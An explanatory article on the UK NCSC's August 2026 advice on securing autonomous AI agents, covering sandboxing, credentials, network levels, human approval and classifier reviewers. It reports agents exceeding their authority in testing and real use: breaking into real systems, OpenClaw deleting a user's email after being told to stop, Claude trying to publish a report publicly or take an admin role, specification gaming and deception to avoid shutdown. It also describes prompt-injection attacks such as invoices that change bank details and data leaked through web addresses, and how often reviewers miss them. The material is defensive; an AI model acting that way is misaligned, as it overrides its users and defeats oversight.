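# The UK NCSC's August 2026 advice on autonomous AI agents

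## The NCSC, AI agents and the warnings before August 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that advises the country on cyber security. On 20 August 2026 it published a blog post, "Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI" (the August advice), with interim advice for organisations that run AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that receives a goal and a set of tools, then chooses and carries out the steps itself. The post followed a summer in which agents under test had broken into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people. It urged organisations to decide how much freedom an agent needs, confine it, monitor it, and be able to stop it immediately.

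The NCSC gives guidance to government, businesses and the public, as UK Defence Journal notes, and supports the national response to major cyber incidents. Its website has separate sections for families, sole traders, small and large organisations, the public sector and security professionals. The August advice is for a narrower audience. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), a bulletin from the professional body for chartered accountants, the NCSC wrote it for the people who design and run the environments where agents operate, in organisations of any size.

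The NCSC is not a regulator, and a firm does not break the law merely by ignoring its August advice. Binding duties come from legislation, some of which Parliament was revising at the time. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules for operators of essential services and extends them to critical suppliers. In late August it was at committee stage in the House of Lords, and ICAEW expected it to become law by the end of the year. The August advice is also provisional. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the NCSC is still preparing formal guidance, which will replace the blog post.

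### How an AI agent works

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text in response to the input it receives. The model produces only text, which a chatbot shows to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent instead passes the text to other software, which acts on it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote, lists the parts of an agent as the model, external tools, outside sources of data, a memory and a means of planning.

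A manager who wants to move a meeting with a supplier from Tuesday to Thursday can ask a chatbot to draft a polite email. The chatbot only produces text, so the manager has to check the calendar, correct the time, paste the email into a mail program and send it.

An agent gets the goal (move the meeting to Thursday), the tools (a calendar and a mailbox) and the credentials for both. A credential is a password, key, token or open session that lets its holder into a system. The work then runs as a cycle:

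1. The model reads the goal and a description of the tools, and writes out a request, such as a search of Thursday's appointments.
2. The software around the model carries out the request, using the credential to get in.
3. That software adds the result to the text in front of the model.
4. The model reads the result and writes its next request, perhaps an email to the supplier.

The cycle repeats until the model marks the job as finished or reaches a preset limit. A designer can also set the cycle to start automatically, for example when an email arrives. Some agents create other agents to handle parts of a job.

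Suppose Thursday is full. A human assistant would probably ask which appointment could be moved. The agent might ask too, or it might cancel the finance director's two o'clock appointment, because the goal was to move the meeting and its calendar access allowed the change. Nothing in the cycle requires anyone to check the change first. The model's output also varies from run to run, so the same agent may take different steps if given the same job tomorrow, and one good performance is weak evidence about the next.

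The damage the agent can do therefore depends heavily on its tools and credentials. As one example of excessive permission, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The supplier's reply also goes into the same stream of text as the manager's instructions. This leaves room for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction.

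### Sandboxes and cyber evaluations

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach and change. One common kind is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, where a program can do damage without harming the real machine. Sandboxes vary widely in strictness. According to its *Incident Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, used virtual machines in July 2026 to keep agents away from its other systems but deliberately left them connected to the open internet. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran a test that month in which agents had no direct internet access; they could install software packages through an internal server and were supposed to reach nothing else (OpenAI, 2026).

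Those tests were cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. AISI runs its evaluations on simulated networks called cyber ranges. An agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. AISI wants to learn whether a model could help someone carry out an attack before the model is released to the public.

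Developers normally use safety classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs, alongside their models. They also train the models to refuse dangerous requests. For cyber evaluations, testers often switch the classifiers off, and OpenAI also used models that were less likely to refuse.

There is a decent argument for testing a model with its filters off, though it sounds reckless. If a model fails a hacking test with its filters on, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or the filters blocked it. The NCSC itself warned in August that attackers or circumstances may defeat built-in safeguards, as Turner reported in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. A tester who wants to know the worst that could happen therefore needs to measure the model without them. OpenAI describes the aim as an estimate of "maximal cyber capabilities".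 AISI gives the same reason, and adds that a realistic test should allow internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

This is a sound way to measure a model's skill. But the tester is running the model with its skills intact and fewer restraints than it would have in any commercial product, so nearly all of the safety has to come from the sandbox and the people watching it. The case for removing the filters also does not by itself justify opening the network, because a tester can measure the model's unfiltered skill on a sealed network, though the test will be somewhat less realistic.

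The evidence from such tests applies only partly to an ordinary business. AISI stresses that the models are not publicly available in the configurations it tested, and it had seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Still, a filter that blocks hacking would not stop an agent from cancelling the wrong meeting or deleting the wrong folder, because neither action looks like hacking.

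### The May guidance

The NCSC and its foreign partners had written about most of these dangers before the summer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the May guidance) appeared on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from five countries wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. They addressed it to government, critical infrastructure and industry. It has no more legal force than the August advice, and it ends with a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice.

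The agencies sort the risks into five classes and illustrate each with an invented case.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job requires. In the agencies' example, a company lets an agent manage purchasing, with broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then do anything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs attribute the activity to a trusted agent, which delays discovery. Security specialists call this pattern, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to act for them, the "confused deputy".

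Design and configuration risks come from faults in how people put the system together. The example is an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account details. The company has added a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing it properly, and the agent checks permissions only once, at start-up, then reuses the result. An attacker who compromises the component can keep exploiting that stale approval. The attacker can also move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company has put only weak barriers between them and this one.

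Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owner never wanted. For example, an agent that installs security patches has permission to write to files across the company's devices. If a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both because its permissions allow it. In another example from the agencies, which involves no malicious actor, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets its goal as written but defeats its purpose. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during a test, and that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which can include misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown.

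Structural risks arise when many agents and tools depend on one another. A small fault makes a group of agents replan endlessly and pass vague subtasks around until the system strains and parts of it fail. Some agents start to invent results, and others treat them as true. One agent then picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back to the rest.

The last class is accountability. For example, several agents might together approve a payment or update a record, and the outcome is wrong. Each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can establish which agent or design choice caused the error.

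Three of these five cases depend on a malicious outsider or insider, and a fourth involves a tool that may be malicious. No attacker was steering the agents that reached real systems that summer. They were pursuing goals their testers had set, so the example in the May guidance closest to the events of July is the agent that disables security updates. The agencies identified the right category but gave this example only one sentence.

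Their central recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. An organisation should start with a clearly defined job, expand the agent's access and independence in phases, and reduce both after failures. It should also ask whether it needs an agent at all, since dropping or simplifying a tedious process may be safer than automating it. A person should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

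The agencies are cautious partly because agents are hard to test. They write that many evaluation methods are still immature, and that the gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". If nobody can show in advance that an agent is safe, it makes sense to start where its mistakes would do little harm. The agencies therefore close by advising that resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk come before efficiency.

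This advice is somewhat at odds with the rest of the document. The agencies open by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support mission-critical work. Later they set out approval rules for "high stakes actions", which an organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would hardly need. Presumably they did not expect every organisation to follow the advice, and wanted those that didn't to have some protection too.

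### The NCSC's summary of 15 May

The May guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices, from cryptographic signing to the wording of tool descriptions. Two weeks later the NCSC published a much shorter post of its own, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which the business site New Business reposted in full.

The NCSC wrote that many of the risks are old, such as poor access control and weak suppliers. Agents make them worse because they have broader access than other AI tools and may interpret a goal in a way no human would expect. They can also act faster than people can meaningfully review, and their choices are hard to explain afterwards.

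The NCSC's post says an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Failing any one of the three is enough. The NCSC set no measure for passing, and understanding is the hardest to assess because, as the NCSC acknowledges in the same post, the workings of advanced AI are notoriously difficult to interpret. If organisations had to explain why the model chose each step, hardly any agent would pass. A workable reading is that the organisation must know what the agent is doing and what effect it has. Monitoring and containment are easier to check, since a security team can see whether an alarm goes off or try to get around a barrier.

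Under the NCSC's advice, people remain responsible for AI agents. Before connecting an agent to real systems or data, an organisation should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The NCSC added that these people need the power and the incentive to intervene, which is sensible because halting a system that colleagues rely on can be unwelcome. It also saw significant benefits in using agents for repetitive, well-understood, low-risk work, and said it was encouraging "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption".

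### From the May warnings to the August advice

Three disclosures followed within two weeks. OpenAI reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Then AISI reported that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations.

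The NCSC responded on 4 August. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called recent incidents "a serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose" and said that detecting problems after they occur would not be enough. The statement discussed no individual cases, according to UK Defence Journal, but UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) presented it as a response to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

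The NCSC said it wrote the August advice because of a number of recent incidents of "unsanctioned or unintended activity", a phrase Heaton (2026) quotes from the post in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. Turner and Infosecurity Magazine give the same reason in similar words, and none of the three reports that the NCSC named a case. It was the press that connected the advice to specific cases. CIR Magazine's news report, *NCSC*, follows a sentence about recent incidents with the figures from AISI's July test, and ICAEW also places the post after AISI's report.

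The inference is a good one, because AISI had put "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in the title of its report 16 days earlier and Whitehouse had spoken of "unsanctioned actions" the same day. But the incidents cannot be the whole explanation, because the NCSC said that its research on agents had been under way for some time and that it was already working with partners on formal guidance.

The sequence in 2026 ran as follows:

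- 1 May: six agencies from five countries publish the May guidance.
- 15 May: the NCSC publishes its own summary, "Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI".
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its models caused the break-in at Hugging Face.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.
- 4 August: AISI discloses that agents in its test acted against real people and organisations, and the NCSC calls for stronger safeguards.
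- 20 August: the NCSC publishes the August advice.

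## The August advice: how much freedom to give an agent

The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy a job needs before they switch an agent on. According to Turner's summary of the August advice, some agents only make suggestions or do low-risk work within tight limits. Others can change production systems, the live systems a business runs on, with little or no human involvement. The more an agent can do by itself, the more harm it can cause if it malfunctions or goes beyond its job.

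An office manager might want an agent to clear a mailbox of 40,000 messages. The agent could list messages for the manager to delete. It could delete only newsletters more than a year old. Or it could delete, file and answer any messages without asking. The list may well be enough. Unsubscribing from the newsletters might be better still, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommended in May that organisations consider that sort of alternative.

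Before choosing any controls, the organisation should also decide how much risk it will accept. Otherwise it can't tell whether the controls are strong enough. Losing an emailed contract could do far more harm than losing a newsletter, though either matters less if the mail system keeps deleted messages for a month. An agent that starts by handling old newsletters may be answering clients a year later. The NCSC also wants organisations to check regularly that an agent's autonomy still fits their tolerance for risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

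### Built-in and added safeguards

The NCSC regards the safeguards that come with a model, chiefly refusal training and safety classifiers, as a baseline that may not be enough in higher-risk settings. Organisations should add their own safeguards if a failure would do more harm than they are prepared to accept. Turner lists classifiers, "deterministic provers" and wider technical controls as possible additions.

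Built-in protection varies a lot between models, judging by a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models. Without added safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When each company's automatic reviewer checked the agent's actions, the rates fell to zero and 5.83%. The ranking deserves some caution, because Anthropic commissioned the test and published it to promote its own product, and OpenAI had already updated its reviewer by then. Still, a gap that wide means a business could lose much of its protection just by switching models.

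Auto mode, in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, is an example of a classifier that checks actions. Before the agent acts, the classifier checks whether the action is irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. If so, it blocks the action, and the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person to approve each step.

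A classifier's judgements are sometimes wrong. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work and found that auto mode missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it missed 7%. Anthropic notes that these attacks were worse than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

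The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for testing a piece of software tell the agent to first download some files with a named tool. The tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. The command looks ordinary because programmers routinely download tools.

A deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same input. A prover, strictly speaking, is software that proves logically that a proposed action obeys a rule. A much simpler check could refuse any command that deletes more than fifty messages at once, and no wording in an email could override it. The weakness of deterministic checks is that somebody has to state the rule exactly. Software can easily count messages, but no simple rule can identify the ones the manager will need in a tax inspection. It therefore makes sense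 to use fixed rules for whatever an organisation can define precisely, and a classifier for the rest.

### Scope and red lines

The NCSC advises organisations to do threat modelling before they deploy an agent, working out what could go wrong, how it could happen and what the effect would be. It says they should write down what the agent's job includes and excludes, along with any "red lines" it must never cross, and consider which networks and services it can reach, directly or indirectly.

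Indirect access is easy to overlook. Many online services send password-reset links by email, so an agent with full access to an office manager's mailbox could also get into the payroll system, even if payroll isn't listed among its tools. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends defining the task narrowly for this sort of reason. An assistant that summarises approved documents poses less risk than one that can open everything.

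The NCSC's reason for writing down even obvious red lines is that an agent "does not have common sense or human traits". Anthropic describes two actions that Claude attempted in its own offices and that auto mode blocked. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

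In both cases the agent was trying to finish its task. The first case also shows why the wording of a red line matters. A rule against emailing documents to outsiders would have allowed putting them on the public website, but a rule that no company document may leave company systems would have prohibited it.

### Instructions, and how an agent loses them

An agent's instructions should set out the goal, the actions it may take, and when it must stop and ask a person. For the mailbox, the instructions might tell the agent to move newsletters more than a year old to the bin, to send nothing and leave clients' messages alone, and to ask if it cannot tell whether something is a newsletter. This is better than "tidy my inbox", which leaves the agent to guess all three.

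An agent can lose even good instructions during a long job. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her real email. Yue told the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On the much larger real one, the agent began deleting messages and continued after Yue told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

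The probable cause was compaction, a routine step in long jobs. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a job fills that window, the software around the model replaces the original text with a summary of the work so far and continues from there. If the summary omits the instruction to wait for approval, the model no longer has access to it. The agent later told Yue that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but this is weak evidence that the rule was still in its context window, because a model will readily produce such an apology when someone reminds it of a rule.

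Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using a simulated mailbox and an openly available OpenAI model. They ran 100 sessions in which the user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards the user sent a neutral message such as "continue", and agents deleted email without permission in 30 sessions. The rule was missing from the compaction summary in 28 of those 30. It survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries, so agents often lost the rule without going on to delete email.

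For long tasks, the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions. Wang and colleagues tested this too, and found that when the user restated the rule straight after compaction, unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. Repetition is therefore well worth doing, but an agent that still deletes email in 13 sessions out of 100 just after being reminded not to shouldn't be trusted with a real mailbox.

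Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, since the tests mostly used small models and often put a single rule at the start of a very long, artificially assembled conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real programming sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of users' instructions. However, summaries dropped 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build.

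Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition. This is a problem for the NCSC's advice on red lines, because summaries tend to lose that kind of instruction. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming test, and the summary prompt explicitly asked the model to preserve constraints. The first summary still lost about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth the agents had lost about two, since each summary drew on the one before.

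Models also differed widely in how many of the three rules their summaries omitted. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, but an organisation would need to test the models it uses.

Wang and colleagues tested a better remedy than repetition. A second, small model read each of the user's messages, copied any standing rules into a separate list, and attached the list to every summary. More than 90% of the rules then survived, and the main model chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of test questions. The remaining failures are the reason for the NCSC's advice to "not rely on prompting alone" and to combine instructions with technical and operational controls. The mailbox agent cannot delete messages if it has no tool for doing so, whatever its summary leaves out.

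SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs.

### Three degrees of human involvement

The NCSC distinguishes three ways of involving people, and the office manager could use any of them to clear the mailbox.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. The agent asks to delete one or more messages and waits until the manager agrees. This can prevent a mistake, provided the manager looks at the messages before agreeing.

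With a human on the loop, the agent deletes messages as it goes, while the manager watches a list of the deletions and can step in. The manager will usually notice a bad deletion only after it has happened, so the arrangement limits damage more than it prevents it. It also depends on a stop control that works from wherever the manager is, which Yue did not have.

With the human out of the loop, the agent works overnight and nobody reviews its deletions. That could be reasonable for old newsletters if the mail system keeps deleted items for a month, but it would be reckless for clients' correspondence.

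The right choice depends on what would happen if the agent did something unexpected, and one job can mix all three. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends keeping people involved, making named individuals or groups responsible for the agent, and backing the oversight with technically enforced controls. Yue had asked for a human in the loop, but only in a sentence of her instructions, and nothing enforced it. If the software around the model had refused to delete anything without a click from her, losing that sentence would have done no harm.

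### How closely people check

An enforced approval step still depends on how well the person reviews each request. Evidence on what people do in practice comes mostly from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its agents and also has a commercial interest in letting those agents work with fewer interruptions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how programmers' habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

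Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening, not as neglect, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). That may be right, but the reasons for interrupting give it only modest support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the common reasons, which also included changes of requirements, had an obvious connection with safety.

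The same study covered 998,481 tool uses by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. These are rough estimates, because Claude classified the tool uses and Anthropic could not see any checks its customers made elsewhere. They also don't show whether the people involved read what they approved.

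Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of requests, and the company's August article put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. People evidently do object when asked about the job as a whole, though many of those rejections may have been matters of taste.

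To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

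The testers were not working on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They may have assumed that nothing they approved could do real damage. If so, the study underestimates how well people review commands in their actual jobs. That assumption is less able to explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same for the first request and the fiftieth. The testers also added little to the classifier, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

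Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people down. But he points out that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn the protection off. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's August figures. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI had seen the same temptation among users of its programming agent, Codex. A user tired of approving trivial commands switches to full access, where the software enforces no rules.

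It makes sense for organisations to keep human approval for the few actions that could do serious harm. For example, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends explicit approval before an agent sends an email outside the organisation or deletes data. Anthropic, while making auto mode the default, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If its estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible is roughly right, a person who approved only those would get about one request per 125 actions.

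OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The drawback is that safety now depends on the sandbox and the reviewer, because the user never sees the 713 actions that the reviewer allowed.

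Rarer requests should get more attention, but people may still defer to the agent when a decision is important. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. 86% of the time, they chose the option the agent favoured. Anthropic had assigned that preference at random, so the analysts were not simply recognising the better answer.

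The most harmful actions therefore need a technical limit as well as a person's approval. In the office manager's case, the agent could move old newsletters to the bin without asking, but it would need approval before sending anything to a client. It would be unable to erase a message permanently, even if someone carelessly approved the deletion.

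## The August advice: limiting, watching and stopping an agent

In its technical recommendations, the NCSC assumes that an agent will sometimes do the wrong thing, however good its instructions are. Most of the recommendations reduce the agent's blast radius, which is everything it could damage or expose if it malfunctioned or someone took it over. The others help people notice trouble early and stop it.

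According to Turner, the NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox, so an organisation first has to decide where the sandbox's boundary lies. Heaton lists five things to consider: where the agent's code runs, its network connections, its powers on its own machine, the identities and credentials it can use, and the data it can read. A gap in one can undo the rest. For example, isolating the machine does little good if the agent on it holds the password to the company's bank account.

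### An invented example: the invoice agent

In this invented example, a wholesaler receives 1,200 invoices a month from 400 suppliers, or about 55 per working day. It sets up an agent to read each invoice, compare it with the purchase order (the record of what the company ordered), and draft a payment in the accounts system. A member of staff approves the payments.

The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent the finance manager's login, which has a password the company changes once a year. The agent can then read 60,000 emails, 40,000 past invoices and purchase orders, 18,000 customer records, 400 supplier records and 250 payroll records. It runs day and night, but staff can watch it only from nine to five on weekdays.

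The company could instead give the agent its own account, which can read the past month's 1,200 invoices, 800 open purchase orders and the 400 supplier records. The account can draft payments but change nothing else, and it works only in office hours.

| | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Records the agent can read | 118,650 | 2,400 |
| Company systems it can enter | 5 (email, accounts, payroll, customer database, online banking) | 2 (invoice mailbox, accounts) |
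| Changes it can make | Anything the finance manager can change | Draft payments |
| Hours a week it runs unwatched | 128 | 0 |
| Time for which a stolen credential works | Up to a year | Up to an hour |

The agent can do its job just as well with narrow access, which exposes about 2% of the records.

The record count understates the difference, because broad access also lets the agent change a supplier's bank details. A fraudster could send an invoice and claim in hidden text that the supplier has changed banks. If the agent updated the details, the next payment would go to the fraudster, and the person approving it would see a familiar name and the right amount. With narrow access, the agent might still accept the false claim, but it could not change the bank details.

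### Identity and credentials

The NCSC advises giving every agent its own identity, separate from those of human users and other systems, and only the permissions its task requires. If the invoice agent uses the finance manager's login, everything it does appears in the logs under the manager's name. Investigators cannot tell which of them made a strange change, and disabling the account would lock the manager out during an incident. With separate accounts, as Heaton points out, staff can identify the agent responsible and switch off only that one.

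Every credential the agent can use is part of its blast radius. Infosecurity Magazine lists the NCSC's examples as API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and authenticated sessions. An API key is a long code that one program sends to another to gain access. An OAuth grant is the permission a person gives by clicking "allow" when an app asks to use their calendar. An SSH key is a file that lets its holder log in to a server remotely, and an authenticated session is a login that is still open. Open sessions are probably the easiest to overlook. If the invoice agent works in a browser where the finance manager has already signed in to the bank, it can reach the company's money even though nobody gave it a bank password.

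Credentials should also have the shortest practical lifetime. In the narrow version of the example, a separate service gives the agent a token that works for an hour and keeps replacing it while the agent is running. A thief who found an old token in a file a week later could not use it, whereas the finance manager's password would probably still work.

A short token lifetime protects much less against a fast attack, because an hour is long enough to copy all 2,400 records. A malfunctioning agent will also keep receiving new tokens until someone stops the service that issues them. The company therefore needs narrow permissions as well.

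The NCSC also suggests keeping credentials away from the agent by using a proxy, a program that relays traffic between two others. The invoice agent requests a purchase order from the accounts system without attaching a key. The proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The model never receives the key, so a malicious invoice cannot cause it to reveal one. The chip maker NVIDIA recommends the same method, which it calls secret injection, in its advice on sandboxes. NVIDIA is concerned partly about environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, because programmers often store keys there and any code the agent runs may be able to read them.

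The proxy must add the key only to requests to the accounts system. Otherwise, the agent could send a request to an attacker's server and the proxy would attach the key. Even a well-built proxy does not stop the agent from misusing its legitimate access. If the agent requests all 400 supplier records one by one, the proxy will add the key to each request.

### The four network levels

Rajeev Raghunarayan of the security company Averlon, commenting on the NCSC's May advice in Information Security Buzz, argued that network access deserves as much attention as identity and permissions. Network access matters because an agent with no permission to change anything can still leak what it reads. Heaton describes an attack in which a document contains malicious instructions for the agent to visit a web address and include private data in the address itself. When the agent requests the page, whoever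 runs the website can read the data in the server's record of visits. Requesting a page can also have other effects, such as confirming an order or starting a password reset.

The NCSC therefore recommends denying network access by default where possible. A firewall blocks every connection except those to destinations on an approved list, called an allowlist. A list of forbidden sites doesn't block a new site that an attacker has just registered. Mistakes are also easier to notice with an allowlist. People complain if it omits a service needed to process invoices, but they are unlikely to notice if a list of forbidden sites omits a malicious one.

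The NCSC sets out four levels of network restriction, and the wholesaler could run its invoice agent at any of them. Suppose 30 of its suppliers put their invoices, 90 a month in total, on their own websites instead of emailing them.

Level 1 is unrestricted internet access. The agent can collect the 90 invoices itself and look up any supplier's VAT number. This takes no work to set up, but it blocks nothing, so a malicious invoice could lead the agent to send all 2,400 records to a stranger.

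Level 2 limits the agent to destinations on an allowlist. The wholesaler would list 34: the mailbox, the accounts system, the model service, the government's VAT checker and the 30 suppliers' websites. The firewall then blocks the connection to the stranger's server. The main drawback is upkeep. When a supplier moves its invoices to a new site, the agent cannot fetch them until someone updates the list.

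This level stops the attack Heaton describes, but his claim that it closes the leak is a little too strong, because an allowlist controls where the agent connects and not what it does there. If the agent is allowed to send email from the approved mailbox, it can email the records to anyone. The wholesaler should therefore also make the mailbox read-only.

Level 3 allows a connection only to the model service. The agent can no longer open the mailbox, the accounts system or any website, so it cannot attack a supplier's website or alter the accounts directly. Other software has to put the invoices and purchase orders into the sandbox and take the draft payments out, which gives the company a convenient place to check the drafts against fixed rules. But the company has to build that software, and staff have to download the 90 website invoices themselves, which takes six hours a month at four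 minutes each.

At level 3, the text of every invoice still goes to the model's provider. Some providers offer a web search that runs on their own servers. The wholesaler would need to turn it off, because the agent could use it to get around the restriction.

At level 4 the agent has no link to the outside world, so the model has to run in the sandbox too. The invoices no longer go to the provider, and an attacker who takes over the agent has no connection through which to send them out. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers the most robust choice to be an isolated, disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded beforehand. The wholesaler would need hardware powerful enough to run a model and someone to maintain it. It could use only models that developers let customers run themselves, which excludes many of the best. Staff would still download the website invoices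 by hand, and the agent could not check VAT numbers online.

None of the levels helps with a misread invoice. If the agent reads £1,200 as £12,000, the wrong figure reaches the accounts system with the rest of the day's drafts, even at level 4. For this wholesaler, level 2 with a read-only mailbox is probably enough, because it prevents the most likely leak and keeps nearly all the benefit. Level 4 would suit an agent that examines malicious software, where one stray connection could harm someone else.

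### Connections that wait for approval

For jobs that need more of the internet than an allowlist can sensibly cover, the NCSC suggests a proxy that can interpret the service or protocol in use (a protocol is the agreed format in which programs communicate) and requires a person to approve anything outside agreed limits. Unlike an ordinary allowlist, which checks only the destination, this kind of proxy can distinguish reading a page from uploading a file to it, though it usually has to decrypt the traffic to do so. If the invoice agent tries to upload something to a supplier's website, the proxy holds the request, shows a member of staff where it is going and what it contains, and lets it through only if that person agrees.

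NVIDIA advises asking for approval every time an agent tries to make a connection that would otherwise break the rules. It does not consider it adequate to approve a connection once and allow it from then on. That is reasonable, since a website that was safe to read one day may not be a safe place to upload a file the next. But people stop reading requests that arrive too often. If the wholesaler required approval for each of the 90 invoices on suppliers' websites, staff would see about four requests a day and could probably give each one proper attention. Approving every connection to the accounts system would mean at least 55 requests a day, nearly all routine, so it makes more sense to put that system on the allowlist.

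### Isolating the machine

Network rules do not protect other programs on the agent's own machine. If the invoice agent shares a server with the payroll software and nothing separates them, one faulty command could delete the payroll files. The NCSC has a similar scale for what it calls compute isolation. Turner describes the lowest level, where the agent runs alongside other work with no isolation, and the highest, where it has dedicated hardware separate from everything else.

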